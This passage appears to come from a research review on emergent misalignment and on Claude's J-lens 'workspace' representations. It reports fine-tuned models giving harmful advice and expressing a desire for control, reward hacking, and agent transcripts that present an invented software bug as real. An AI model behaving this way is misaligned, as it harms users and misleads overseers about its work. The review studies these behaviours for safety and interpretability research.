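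Haseeb and Tahir then asked whether the models also share components. They fine-tuned three copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. For each copy, they found the five attention heads that contributed most to its misalignment direction, and three of the five were the same in every copy. During generation, they replaced the output of each copy's five heads with the output of the original model's heads.

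Nadaf's main experiment started with a model that had not been fine-tuned to misbehave. Nadaf gave it the same replies after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and after one describing the speaker as cautious. Because the replies were identical, the difference in activations reflected the described speaker. These differences gave a set of directions for each of four subjects, including code, and the sets overlapped heavily. Nadaf removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice and, separately, added them to the original model.

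| Intervention | Misaligned answers before | After | After the same intervention on random heads or directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original output restored in five heads, medical copy | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| The same, financial copy | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| The same, sports copy | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |
| Persona directions removed throughout training | 27.7% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Persona directions added to the original model | 0.0% | 45.4% | 0.0% |

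The last two rows are strong evidence that the directions matter, since removing them prevents the effect and adding them produces it. But removing them also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice it was being trained on, so it may have removed the ability to represent a bad character at all. Removing the directions after training instead of during it eliminated about a third of the misalignment.

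Li and colleagues dispute that there is one general direction for misalignment. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but the direction from insecure code had a similarity of −0.04 with the medical one and 0.18 with the financial one. Ablating the medical model's own direction reduced the medical model's misalignment from 4.5 to 1.3 percent, while ablating the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.3 percent.

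This weakens the case that bad code and bad advice work through the same direction. It doesn't directly conflict with Nadaf's finding, because a model could represent a reckless speaker similarly in code and medicine before fine-tuning, yet the two kinds of training could change it in different ways. Wang and colleagues also found that insecure code gave GPT-4o the most distinctive pattern of active features and misbehaviour. That model's answers more often expressed a desire for control, while models trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice.

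### Where the effect is weak or absent

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, but of the 12 open models they trained on insecure code, only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B showed it in both of their training runs. The effect tended to be stronger in larger models, with a correlation of 0.67.

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026), Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues trained eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour outside the subject of training. The average change ranged from 0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 in Ministral-3-14B, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result), with no clear relation to model size. Their largest model had 70 billion parameters, so they could not have detected the threshold around 200 billion that Schreiber and Goldstein's results suggest. But Ministral's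 score shows that a model doesn't have to be large to be susceptible to some datasets, although part of that score may reflect a loss of ability.

Insecure code was among the datasets with weaker effects. It produced a rate of 0.00 on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, averaged over the eight models, but discriminatory answers increased by 0.18 on the same 0-to-1 scale. A model can therefore pass the original test even though training has changed its answers to other questions.

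Small differences in the data can also matter. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the length of the training answers explained much of how quickly misalignment seemed to disappear under retraining. Li and colleagues found that datasets written as code caused about half as much misalignment as the same content written as advice or ordinary chat. They also used the original model's activations to measure the distance between each of 822 test prompts and the training prompts. The fine-tuned model's answers tended to be more harmful on prompts closer to the training prompts, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Instructing the original model to act evil produced no such consistent pattern. The training seems to affect prompts according to how similar they are to the training prompts, rather than simply making the model act as an evil character.

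### How training can keep a behaviour narrow

Researchers have also asked why a model trained on bad code does not learn only to write bad code. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes one answer, that the broad solution, in which the model also behaves badly on other subjects, is more stable and has a lower loss (the measure of error that training reduces). But narrower solutions exist. Schreiber and Goldstein saved their models at intervals and found that, on average, the models had learned 93 percent of the coding task before misalignment appeared. In five of the seven training runs with misalignment, stopping earlier would have avoided it and kept at least 90 percent of the task. Stopping early did not work for reckless medical advice, where misalignment appeared as the models learned the task.

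Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured the spread more precisely. Let p_in be the share of unsafe answers on the subject of training, and p_out the share on another subject. Across five models, the two shares approximately followed

Φ⁻¹(p_out) = α + β · Φ⁻¹(p_in),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, and the slope β measures how strongly changes on one subject carry over to the other. Different learning rates and training lengths mostly moved the models along the same line, so they reduced the spread by weakening what the models learned. Changing which layers to train altered the line itself. From medical advice to do-it-yourself advice, the slope was 0.63 when they trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three.

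Early changes may spread further because later layers can use whatever an early layer adds to the residual stream. Shi similarly argued that new facts failed in two-step questions because fine-tuning had put them too near the output for other steps to use. Such isolation makes a new fact less useful, but it also helps keep a bad habit from spreading. Depth doesn't fully explain the spread, though, because excessive flattery spread almost completely whichever layers Mukherjee and colleagues trained.

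How far a habit spreads also depends on the role the model plays during training. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) taught models habits, such as mentioning goblins, each under a fixed instruction. Habits learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely, while those learned under instructions further from the model's default character tended to appear only with that instruction. In another experiment, they penalised changes to a reference character during training. This cut *reward hacking*, or earning a high score without doing the task properly, from 42–55 percent to at most 0.2 percent, and the models still became more accurate.

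### A disposition without new knowledge

GPT-4o could already write what a villain would say about dictators or ways to make money. The 6,000 coding examples made it more likely to do so but taught it nothing about those subjects. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) proposes that directions for character traits are "gateway features", which give access to abilities already in the weights. If so, the training spread a disposition, and the experiment does not show that a fact learned in code is available in conversation. Testing that would require teaching a model a new fact through code alone, for example with programs that pay Lena Hart in yen because she is a Japanese citizen, and then asking about her citizenship.

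A model with this kind of sharing can still be incoherent. A model that gives a hostile answer in 20 percent of samples gives a different kind of answer in the rest, sometimes to the same question. In Nadaf's fine-tuned model, the rate of misaligned answers ranged from zero on some questions to nearly half on others. Here, training on one task makes the model's behaviour on other tasks less consistent because the tasks share a representation.

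### The assistant in 31 languages

Character directions may also differ between languages. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) studied the helpful assistant, the character that Qwen3-32B adopts by default. In each of 31 languages, they took the model's average activation as the assistant and subtracted its average activation while it played other roles, such as an alien or a soldier.

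The similarity between each language's direction and the English one averaged 0.743, ranging from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. Two independent measurements had a similarity of 0.969 in English and 0.886 in Swahili, so noise does not explain the gap. Languages with more text on the web generally had directions closer to the English one, but Chinese was an exception at 0.621.

Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would score close to zero, so even the Swahili direction has something in common with the English one. The differences between the directions had a small effect on behaviour. Yoo and colleagues gave the model harmful requests in nine languages and a prompt telling it to play an amoral character. Steering away from the assistant along a language's own direction produced harmful help 2.1 percentage points more often than steering along the English direction.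 Yoo and colleagues used machine translations that no native speaker had checked, and ran the steering tests on only one model. They also did not test whether misalignment learned in English spreads less to Swahili than to Spanish, as the distances between the directions might suggest.

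## A small set of widely used representations in Claude

Most of the experiments described so far compared two or three tasks at a time. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for representations that a model uses in many tasks. They began with what Claude can report, much as scientists who study the global workspace in people rely heavily on what people can report. They found the directions in Claude's activations that dispose it to say particular words, then tested whether Claude also uses those directions when it reasons silently, plans a rhyme or answers different questions about a country. Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and some of the main ones also covered Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

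### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens works only if a middle layer uses roughly the same directions for words as the final layer does, and in earlier layers its readings are often meaningless. The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, corrects for differences between layers by measuring how a change in one layer affects the model's later output.

Suppose that a researcher adds a small list of numbers, δ, to the activation at layer ℓ and position t. The change passes through the remaining layers. At the same position, or at some later position t′, the final activation shifts by approximately

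(∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t) δ.

The part in brackets is a *Jacobian*, a table of how fast each number in the final activation changes as each number in the earlier one changes. Multiplying the shift by the scoring matrix O shows which words have become more likely at t′.

A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to mention a concept with whatever that prompt requires. In a question about how many legs a spider has, for example, a push towards "spider" might mainly raise the score of "8". Over a large variety of texts, such particular uses should largely cancel out and leave the tendency to say "spider". Gurnee and colleagues therefore averaged the Jacobians over starting positions, over all the positions that follow and over 1,000 passages of ordinary text:

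J_ℓ = average over t, t′ ≥ t and prompts of ( ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ).

To read an activation, they apply this average and then the model's usual last step:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax( O · norm( J_ℓ h_ℓ ) ),

where norm is the model's own rescaling of the numbers. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation disposes the model to say, now or later. If J_ℓ left every activation as it was, the formula would reduce to the logit lens. Each row of the matrix O J_ℓ is the J-lens direction for one token.

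Later positions matter because models often retrieve information before they use it. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives an example in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of three reviews that Anthropic invited. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a model retrieves "basketball" as soon as it processes "Jordan", although the next word is "plays", so a method that looks only for the next word can easily miss the retrieval.

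Another method, the tuned lens, learns its correction by predicting the model's final output, so it tends to skip intermediate steps. On a question that required Claude to think of Mars and then its colour, the tuned lens showed "red" from early on, while the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red".

An average of many Jacobians need not resemble any one of them. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, worked out which directions the averaging favours. For a direction v of length 1,

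‖J_ℓ v‖ = a(v) · p(v) · c(v).

Here a(v) is the average size of the effect that a push along v has on the final layer. The factors p(v) and c(v), which range from 0 to 1, measure how well the effects agree across later positions and across contexts, respectively. The lens therefore favours directions whose effects are large and consistent across both. In four open models, J-lens directions were more consistent in both respects than random directions.

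The simple average is also noisy. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) reports that the lens improves considerably if researchers keep only the 10 to 20 percent of positions with the strongest effects. According to *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), keeping the top 20 percent helped recover unspoken steps on five of six tasks in Qwen3-8B. Some failures of the original lens may therefore come from the lens itself rather than from the model.

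### The J-space and how to swap a word

A model's vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has numbers, so some combination of J-lens directions may reproduce any activation at all. The *J-space* is narrower. It contains only activations that are a sum of a few J-lens directions, usually no more than 25, none with a negative weight. Researchers find the J-space part of an activation by searching for the sum of this kind that comes closest to it:

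h = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c_k v_k + r.

The remainder r contains everything else and is much larger. In Sonnet 4.5, the J-space part accounts for at most 10 percent of the variance in the activations.

To test whether Claude uses a word that the lens shows, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged it for another. If an activation contains an amount a of the direction for "spider" and an amount b of the direction for "ant", the swap gives each the other's amount:

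h′ = h + (b − a) v_spider + (a − b) v_ant.

The swap leaves everything at right angles to these two directions unchanged. The researchers usually make the same swap at every position in the text and across a band of middle layers.

### One swap, several questions

In the test closest to the definition of availability, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude several unfinished sentences about France, such as "the capital of France is", "most people in France speak" and "France is on the continent of". They swapped the directions for France and China in the same way each time, and Claude answered with China's capital, language and continent.

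They then ran 192 swaps with countries, months, animals and number words, using four kinds of question and twelve pairs of items in each category. The right answer for the new item became Claude's first choice in 76 swaps, or 40 percent. Doubling the size of the change raised the total to 101, or 53 percent, but about half of the swaps still failed. A swap that merely confused Claude would hardly ever lead it to, for example, the right continent for the new country, so confusion is unlikely to explain the successes.

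Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. They tended to fail when the original word's direction had been only weakly active beforehand. Claude may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in directions that do not match those for the number words. The results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The successful swaps changed which country Claude was dealing with, while the facts about China came from wherever Claude stores them. Several kinds of recall can therefore start from one representation of a country, but each kind may not be able to retrieve everything Claude has learned about that country. For example, if Claude had learned about Lena Hart's new citizenship from a few repeated sentences, the direction for Japan might work in all these questions and still not become active when a program required her currency.

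### Steps that Claude does not write down

The word "spider" appears neither in the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" nor in Claude's answer, "8", but the J-lens shows it in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the representation of "spider" with that of "ant", Claude answered "6". Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the right new answer 54 percent of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

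He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, study networks that have a workspace by design. A component in such a network may ignore a message, pass it on or combine it with its own knowledge. To tell which it does, they transplant a message from another input, chosen so that each possibility leads to a different answer. The spider question works similarly. Ignoring the swap would give "8", repeating the new word would give "ant", and only combining it with knowledge about ants should give "6".

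Gurnee and colleagues compared this swap with one that exchanged the answers themselves. Swapping the animal, the unspoken step, took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network, which suggests that Claude uses the animal before it has the number. This is evidence against the alternative that the direction for "ant" already contains a little of "6", so that the swap inserts part of the answer directly. Nanda thinks the timing also counts against a related explanation in Claude. When asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might add a general "Frenchness" to a direction for capital cities without first identifying France.

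Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas with California in Haiku 3.5 using California features from a similar question about another city. The J-lens directions come from averages over ordinary text, so their success is better evidence that Claude uses the same pattern for a concept inside a two-step question as it does elsewhere.

The method also works on at least one couplet. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the J-lens showed "fight" before Claude had written any of the second line, "Prepared to face the coming fight." Replacing the direction for "fight" with the one for "light" made Claude end the line with "morning light" instead. A direction that was not specific to verse thus served as the plan for a rhyme and influenced the word before it.

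The researchers also used the J-lens to follow a longer calculation. Given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Opus 4.5 answers 49. The J-lens's top word was 21 at about 71 percent of the network's depth, 42 at about 79 percent, and 49 only in the last layers. Nanda finds this result especially persuasive because the numbers appear in the order the calculation requires, and because an independent method of finding the directions gave the same depths.

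A direction can represent a decision as well as a thing or number. In another prompt, Claude read a history of choices between A and B and learned that the last choice had made it either happy or sad. It then had to repeat that choice or switch. Words such as "repeat" or "switch" appeared in the J-space accordingly, and swapping one for the other reversed Claude's choice, whichever it had been.

When Claude was asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the J-lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger". Swapping these for "long" and "longer" made Claude answer with the Chinese word for "long". Nanda is more cautious about this result because the directions for an English word and its Chinese translation may overlap. If they do, the swap would partly change the Chinese answer directly. Lindsey and colleagues' experiments on opposites in three languages are better evidence for the same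 conclusion.

### Does the rest of the activation matter?

A successful swap does not show that the J-space is special, because another direction for the same concept might work just as well. Gurnee and colleagues therefore split whole representations into a J-space part and a remainder.

The researchers first tested what Claude can report. Asked to think of a sport and then name it, Sonnet 4.5 said "Soccer", but after a swap of representations it said "Rugby". The researchers also obtained a representation of a concept without using the J-lens. They recorded the activation just before Claude responded to "Tell me about" followed by the concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split the result into a J-space part, made of 16 J-lens directions, and the remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the variance. They scaled the two parts to the same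 size and used each in the swap.

They did much the same for the unspoken step in 90 two-step questions, this time collecting activations from several prompts that implied the same step in different ways. The J-space part accounted for 10 to 15 percent of the variance.

| What the researchers swapped | New item among Claude's top five reports | New answer first in two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
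| J-lens directions for the words | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the representation | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row tests how the remainder has any effect. Later layers might read the concept from the remainder and write it into the J-space. When the researchers prevented this by holding the relevant J-space weights at their original values, most of the effect disappeared.

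The results for reports are not very surprising, because the J-lens selects directions by their influence on what Claude says. The results for two-step questions are more informative, because a small part of the representation had most of the effect on Claude's answers even though Claude never had to say the word that part stood for.

The same kind of split gave the opposite result in a smaller model. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) examined whether Llama-3.1-8B accepts a value in an arithmetic problem. The model's decisions did not change when the J-space parts were swapped between runs in which it accepted the value and runs in which it did not. Swapping the remainders reproduced the full effect. This held whether the J-space part contained 5 directions or 200. At the point of decision, the J-lens showed words such as "but" and "instead", which belong to the wording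 of the answer. In this model, at least, whether it accepts or rejects evidence depends on something outside the J-space.

Claude can be ready to report a concept without being about to say it. In another experiment, the researchers told Claude in the prompt that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and asked what it noticed. They added the direction for "lightning" to its activations throughout the user's message. Claude named lightning when it described the thought, but did not say the word earlier in its answer.

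Gurnee and colleagues also used training to test the connection between Claude's reports and its silent reasoning. If Claude reasons with the things it is disposed to say, changing what it would say if interrupted should change what it does when nobody interrupts. They trained Haiku 4.5 to reflect on principles such as honesty when interrupted during a task and asked to do so. They then had it summarise the progress so far in 27 transcripts where an agent had invented a software bug, without asking it to reflect. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale where 1 means presenting the invented bug as real.

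Removing 176 J-lens directions for words about ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 and left the untrained model's at 0.25. Nanda notes that many theories could have motivated such training, so the improvement is weak evidence about the J-lens. The removal is more specific evidence because it undid most of the improvement without making the untrained model less honest. As with the insecure code, the training spread a disposition.

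### Which layers, and how much at once

The J-space seems to have this role only in the middle of the network. Up to about 38 percent of Sonnet 4.5's depth, the J-lens mostly produces noise. From about 92 percent onwards, it shows the word Claude is about to write. In between, the same words often stay active over many positions in the text, even when they have little to do with the next word. CKA comparisons of the J-lens directions at different layers also divide the network into a large middle block and two others, one on each side.

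About 25 J-lens directions are typically active at once in these layers, but several can belong to one idea. After Claude reads "shark", for example, the J-lens also shows "whale", "fish" and "ocean". To measure capacity better, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude lists of 80 words. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read were present at any comma, and only one or two at any single layer. When all the words were animals, nearly the whole list was present after Claude had read the first few, including words it had not reached, so it was evidently representing the category rather than remembering the items. When the list changed from animals to colours, a single colour displaced most of the animals.

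A list of active words leaves out how the words relate. The J-lens may show "spider", "legs" and "eight", but not that eight is the number of legs. This matters for knowledge, since most facts are relations. "Japan" could be active while Claude writes about Lena Hart because it is her country, her publisher's country or the setting of her novel. As Barez and colleagues also point out, the lens works one token at a time, while many concepts take several tokens. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may organise the contents of its workspace in ways their method cannot detect.

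Two measurements of the weights suggest that the model spreads J-space content widely. First, in the middle layers, the next MLP amplifies a J-lens direction roughly ten times as much as a random direction, but gives no such advantage to the directions that individual neurons write. Second, Gurnee and colleagues identified the 1 percent of attention heads in these layers that copied J-lens directions most strongly and faithfully from one position to another.

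Disabling these heads changed the J-space more than it changed what Claude wrote. At the most affected layers, 67 percent of the top 25 words in the J-lens remained, compared with 86 percent after disabling random heads. Claude's first choice for the next word changed at only 5 percent of positions, compared with 2 percent for random heads. But Claude reported an implanted thought in only 9 percent of trials, down from 54 percent. The content evidently has to move between positions for Claude to report it later, although most ordinary text does not depend on these heads.

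### Did the method guarantee the result?

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel thinks much of this result was inevitable. In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* (2026), an essay in his newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, he argues that the J-lens measures little more than "smeared reportability". He suggests that broadcast may only mean that later layers are more likely to use information that is easy to report. He notes that even the logit lens, which measures more directly what a model is about to say, captures much of the same structure.

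Hoel also objects to leaving the last layers out of the workspace. If the workspace consists of reportable information, the layers just before the output should belong to it. Gurnee and colleagues admit that they drew this boundary somewhat after the fact and have no principled definition of it.

He mainly objects to using such results as evidence of consciousness. A theory that equates consciousness with reportable information cannot fail a test that relies on reports, and he considers such a theory trivial. His objection is weaker against a claim about availability. The J-lens is built so that a push towards "ant" tends to make Claude say "ant", but this does not guarantee that the same push will make Claude say "6" in one question and something else that is true of ants in another, or that the remainder, which contains most of the variance, will have so little effect.

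Hoel's argument is stronger against the measurements of the weights. Ostrow and colleagues' formula implies that the lens favours directions with large and consistent effects, so it is not very surprising that later layers amplify them. Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI systems, make a similar point in their commentary, but they reject the charge that the central finding is trivial, since nobody could have predicted the whole set of effects from the definition. The swaps are therefore the better evidence, and the measurements of the weights suggest a plausible way for the content to reach so many places.

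### One store or several?

Butlin and colleagues distinguish three claims. The most modest is that Claude has a *privileged set* of representations, which it can report, reason with and use flexibly. They think the evidence for this is strong. A *privileged stream* would also require the representations to form a unit, with common mechanisms that control what enters and how the contents affect other processes. A full *global workspace* would have further requirements, including specialised modules that all receive the same contents.

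Claude could have a set of widely used representations without a stream if some were accessible because they help with arithmetic, others because they help with creative writing, and the two groups hardly affected each other. Butlin and colleagues offer this as an illustration, not as a likely description of Claude. All the representations would still show up in the J-lens, because they can all lead to words, but Claude might be unable to use the result of a calculation when writing a poem.

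The swaps do not rule this out. Each of the sixteen kinds of question belonged to one category, so a country direction only had to work in four questions about countries. The couplet and the sum both used J-lens directions, but no experiment carried a result from one to the other. Interference is better evidence for a common store. Claude could think about two concepts at once when Gurnee and colleagues told it to, but it had difficulty with several steps of silent arithmetic while holding an unrelated concept. If arithmetic had its own store, the extra concept should not have mattered much. However, the effect was moderate, and the two tasks may compete for something other than space in a common store.

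Butlin and colleagues see further signs of a stream in the limited capacity and in how one step of reasoning leads to the next, but they find neither conclusive. The count of active directions omits any concept without a one-token name, so the real capacity could be larger. The attention heads that relay J-space content might provide a common mechanism, but their scores are averages, and each head may relay only part of that content.

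Nanda gives a reason to expect shared directions even without a full workspace. A model that has retrieved "basketball" may need it for an answer, a description of a stadium or a comparison with another player. It is efficient for every circuit that writes the concept to use the same direction, because every circuit that reads it can then read from that direction.

Nothing in training chooses a common format for the circuits, so they have to converge on one. Nanda suggests that the direction for saying a word is a natural one to converge on. Different prompts push the circuits in somewhat different directions. If many of these pushes agree at least slightly with the direction for the word, that agreement accumulates while the rest cancels out. This would explain why a method based on speech finds representations that Claude also uses without saying the word.

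The same reasoning predicts exceptions. If only one circuit reads what another writes, the two can work without a standard format and may use a direction that no other circuit uses. A fact that has appeared in only one kind of task could end up with this kind of connection.

### Repeating the experiments in open models

Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, with 25 passages of text instead of 1,000. Nanda considers the core claims replicated, but the results were uneven:

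| Experiment | Result in Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Changing a report by a swap | Weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind on instruction | Moderate success |
| Content shared between languages | Replicated, for both reading and swapping |
| Unspoken step in two-step questions | Swap worked, but swapping the answer always worked better |
| Planned rhymes | Did not replicate |
| Steps in arithmetic | Did not replicate |

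Nanda suspects that the two-step questions were too easy and used pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions are closely related. For the failures with rhymes and arithmetic, he suggests either a mistake in the experiments or a less capable model. Qwen may also handle these tasks differently. Ma and Rui and others had earlier found that many open models do not seem to store a planned rhyme at the line break, which fits the failure with rhymes. The evidence that rhymes and arithmetic use the same kind of representation comes mainly from Claude.

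Qwen's vocabulary includes Chinese tokens for whole phrases, such as "what does it mean". The researchers who ran the replication also found that the J-lens showed four of these tokens on ambiguous text, including lines of poetry, crossword clues and tweets. When they pushed the activations away from these tokens' directions, Qwen more often missed the pun in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" and praised the egg's nutritional value instead. In another case, it stopped rhyming in the middle of a poem. If the result holds up, one small group of directions helps Qwen recognise what kind of text it is reading in several different tasks. However, the researchers tested only two hand-picked prompts of each kind, and pushing activations that far may also damage them in other ways.

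Hoel also objects that an outside analysis of open models, which he treats as preliminary, did not find the three sharp blocks of layers that appear in Sonnet 4.5. Nanda's team found an intermediate pattern, with a middle region made of two or three overlapping bands. Gurnee and colleagues themselves report more gradual transitions in some models and say that their sampling of layers exaggerates the sharpness. The three-part division may therefore be partly a peculiarity of Sonnet 4.5. But the swaps do not depend on sharp boundaries, and a representation can be widely available without them.

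### What differs from the brain

Dehaene and Naccache welcome the results but list several missing features. Some of their objections led to new experiments before the paper appeared.

An early draft did not show the sudden ignition that their theory predicts. Gurnee and colleagues then gave Claude artificial mixtures of two country names, ranging from all one country to all the other, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In the early layers, the activation followed the proportions fairly smoothly. From about 38 percent of the depth onwards, it jumped to one country or the other at a threshold. The researchers could see this jump without the J-lens, so it is independent evidence that something changes at that depth. Hoel replies that any model has to settle on an interpretation of ambiguous input somewhere.

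Dehaene and Naccache also thought that 25 active concepts were too many, since most estimates of human working memory are three or four items. The word-list experiments largely resolved this objection by showing that Claude holds only a few unrelated ideas at once. Dehaene and Naccache still doubt that Claude's limits are the same as a person's.

Unlike the brain's workspace in Dehaene and Naccache's theory, the J-space has no specialised neurons of its own, a difference they regard as a matter of implementation. Claude also lacks the loops that let brain areas send information back and forth and keep a thought active. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) likewise notes that the findings concern a single pass through the network and do not establish the recurrence that several theories of consciousness require. Gurnee and colleagues reply that a stack of layers can imitate a loop for a limited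 number of steps, and that Claude can continue for longer by writing words and reading them back.

A process in the brain can in principle read the workspace whenever the information arrives. Claude lacks the loops that would allow this, so if "Japan" first becomes active at 80 percent of Claude's depth, no component at 40 percent can use it anywhere in the text until Claude has written it down.

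## What Claude can still do when those representations are removed

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether fluent writing depends on widely available representations by damaging those representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used the J-lens directions that dispose the model to say particular words. In some experiments they swapped one direction for another, and in others they removed the strongest directions. Claude lost much of its ability to reason silently, but it could usually still write well-formed text.

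### A Spanish passage and a French answer

The researchers gave Claude a short passage in Spanish that never named its language, along with a question or instruction. They swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" at the tokens of the question.

| Task | Answer without the swap | Answer with the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
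| Give the word for "hello" in it | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language partway through (it does, to French) | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the answers to the first four tasks followed the swap on essentially every trial, while the last two tasks hardly changed. Claude would call the passage French in one run and continue it in Spanish in another. Someone who saw only the continuation would have no reason to suspect a problem.

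The J-lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in all these tasks, including those that did not depend on that representation. A researcher who only read the lens while Claude continued the passage might have concluded that the representation determined the language of the next word.

*J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the Hugging Face website, describes the result as two routes for using the same fact. One supports automatic language processing, and the other lets Claude report the language and reason about it. But Claude may not need the fact that a passage is in Spanish to continue it, because the Spanish words are still in the prompt and each makes more Spanish likely. Claude might therefore have one general-purpose representation of which language a passage is in, and separate knowledge of Spanish grammar and vocabulary that doesn't depend on that representation.

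The swap may also have been too narrow to affect the continuation. In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, Huang and Wang showed the Canadian flag to Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that accepts images and text. When they swapped the single direction for "Canada" with the one for "Australia", the model named Australia as the country but still gave Ottawa as the capital. Replacing the activation's component along up to 25 directions for each country changed the capital it gave to Canberra.

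In a larger test with 50 flags, five directions per country were enough to redirect nearly every answer about a capital, if the researchers chose directions that together closely reproduced the model's activation. About eight directions for different forms of the country's name redirected fewer than half of the answers. Swapping one word can therefore change what a model reports while leaving enough of the old concept for other uses. This can't fully explain Claude's results, because its answers about authors and currencies did follow the one-word swap, but a broader swap might have affected the continuation too.

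### Information that enters when a task calls for it

"Spanish" was in the J-space whether or not Claude needed it there, but this isn't true of the length of a line of text. When Claude continues a passage that breaks its lines at a fixed width, it has to track how many characters each line contains. Gurnee and colleagues gave it such passages and asked it to continue the text, say how long a line is, or give the first letter of that number.

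When asked for the line length in one passage, Claude answered 46, and when asked for the first letter of that number, it answered F, for "forty-six". When Claude continued the text instead, it broke the line in about the right place, although the J-lens showed no numbers. The J-lens showed numbers at 20 positions when Claude had to state the length, and at even more when it had to give the letter, even though it never wrote a number in that task.

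The researchers then swapped every number in the forties for the corresponding one in the sixties. The stated length changed to 65 and the letter to S, but the line break stayed where it was. Across eleven passages, Claude did all three tasks correctly nearly every time without the swap, and the swap had the same pattern of effects.

The line break did not move, but this adds little to the evidence, because swapping two inactive directions changes almost nothing. More importantly, Claude used the length while the lens showed no sign of it. Claude must therefore represent the length in some other form, as Gurnee and some of the same colleagues had found in earlier work on line breaks.

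By the definition of availability, the line length is not siloed, or at least not entirely, while Claude is only breaking lines. Claude could use it for a task as odd as finding the first letter of the number's name, so its absence from the J-space at one moment did not prevent Claude from using it at another. However, the experiment does not show whether Claude transferred a count it already had or made a new one in response to the question. Gurnee and colleagues say they have not identified what causes a representation to enter the J-space.

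Claude is also unreliable at bringing content into these representations when asked. In another experiment, researchers told Claude Opus 4.5 to silently keep track of line widths. When a number topped the J-lens ranking, it was the right one between 14 and 56 percent of the time, depending on the wording of the instruction.

Grammar provides more examples. Claude read a passage that called for an adjective and continued it with "unacceptable". The word "adjective" appeared in the J-lens only if the question before the passage asked for the part of speech. The results were similar for tense, British spelling, singular and plural, formality and tone. Claude's next word fit each property whether or not the property's name was in the J-space. Stich's speaker also relies on a rule of grammar without being able to reason with it, but Claude can name the property when asked.

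Content can also enter the J-space without changing how Claude represents the text itself. When the researchers told Claude to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was Python, "python" rose in the J-lens by several standard deviations. They also used a probe for real Python code, with the probe's J-space part removed. The instruction moved this probe by no more than about one standard deviation, whereas examples that really had the property being probed for moved such probes by three to six.

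Huang and Wang found that questions similarly affect what is readable in models that process images. They wrote a question about each of three objects in each of 100 photographs, identifying the object without naming it, for example by its colour or position. They counted a layer as successful on a photograph only if the right object outranked the other two for all three questions. The success rate was close to zero in the early layers of the language part of Qwen3-VL-8B and rose sharply in the middle layers. The rise was much smaller when a plain grey image replaced the photograph, so clues in the questions cannot explain most of the rise with photographs.

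One picture showed a blue cup on the left and a yellow book on the right. A question about the object on the left made "cup" more readable than "book" inside the model. It also made "blue" more readable over many of the middle layers, although the question didn't mention colour. When told to ignore the book and name the other object, the model answered "cup", as it did to a direct question, but "book" became much less readable. In another picture, with a dog in front and a cat beside a distant tree, a question about the distance made "tree" readable several layers before the answer, "cat".

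These rankings show what the lens can read, while the flag experiment is better evidence that the model uses such content. Huang and Wang also examined a model at several stages of training. Concepts became readable to a lens early, but the model could reliably bring up the right one for each question only later, so for part of its training it contained information that it could not reliably retrieve when asked.

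### Removing the ten strongest directions

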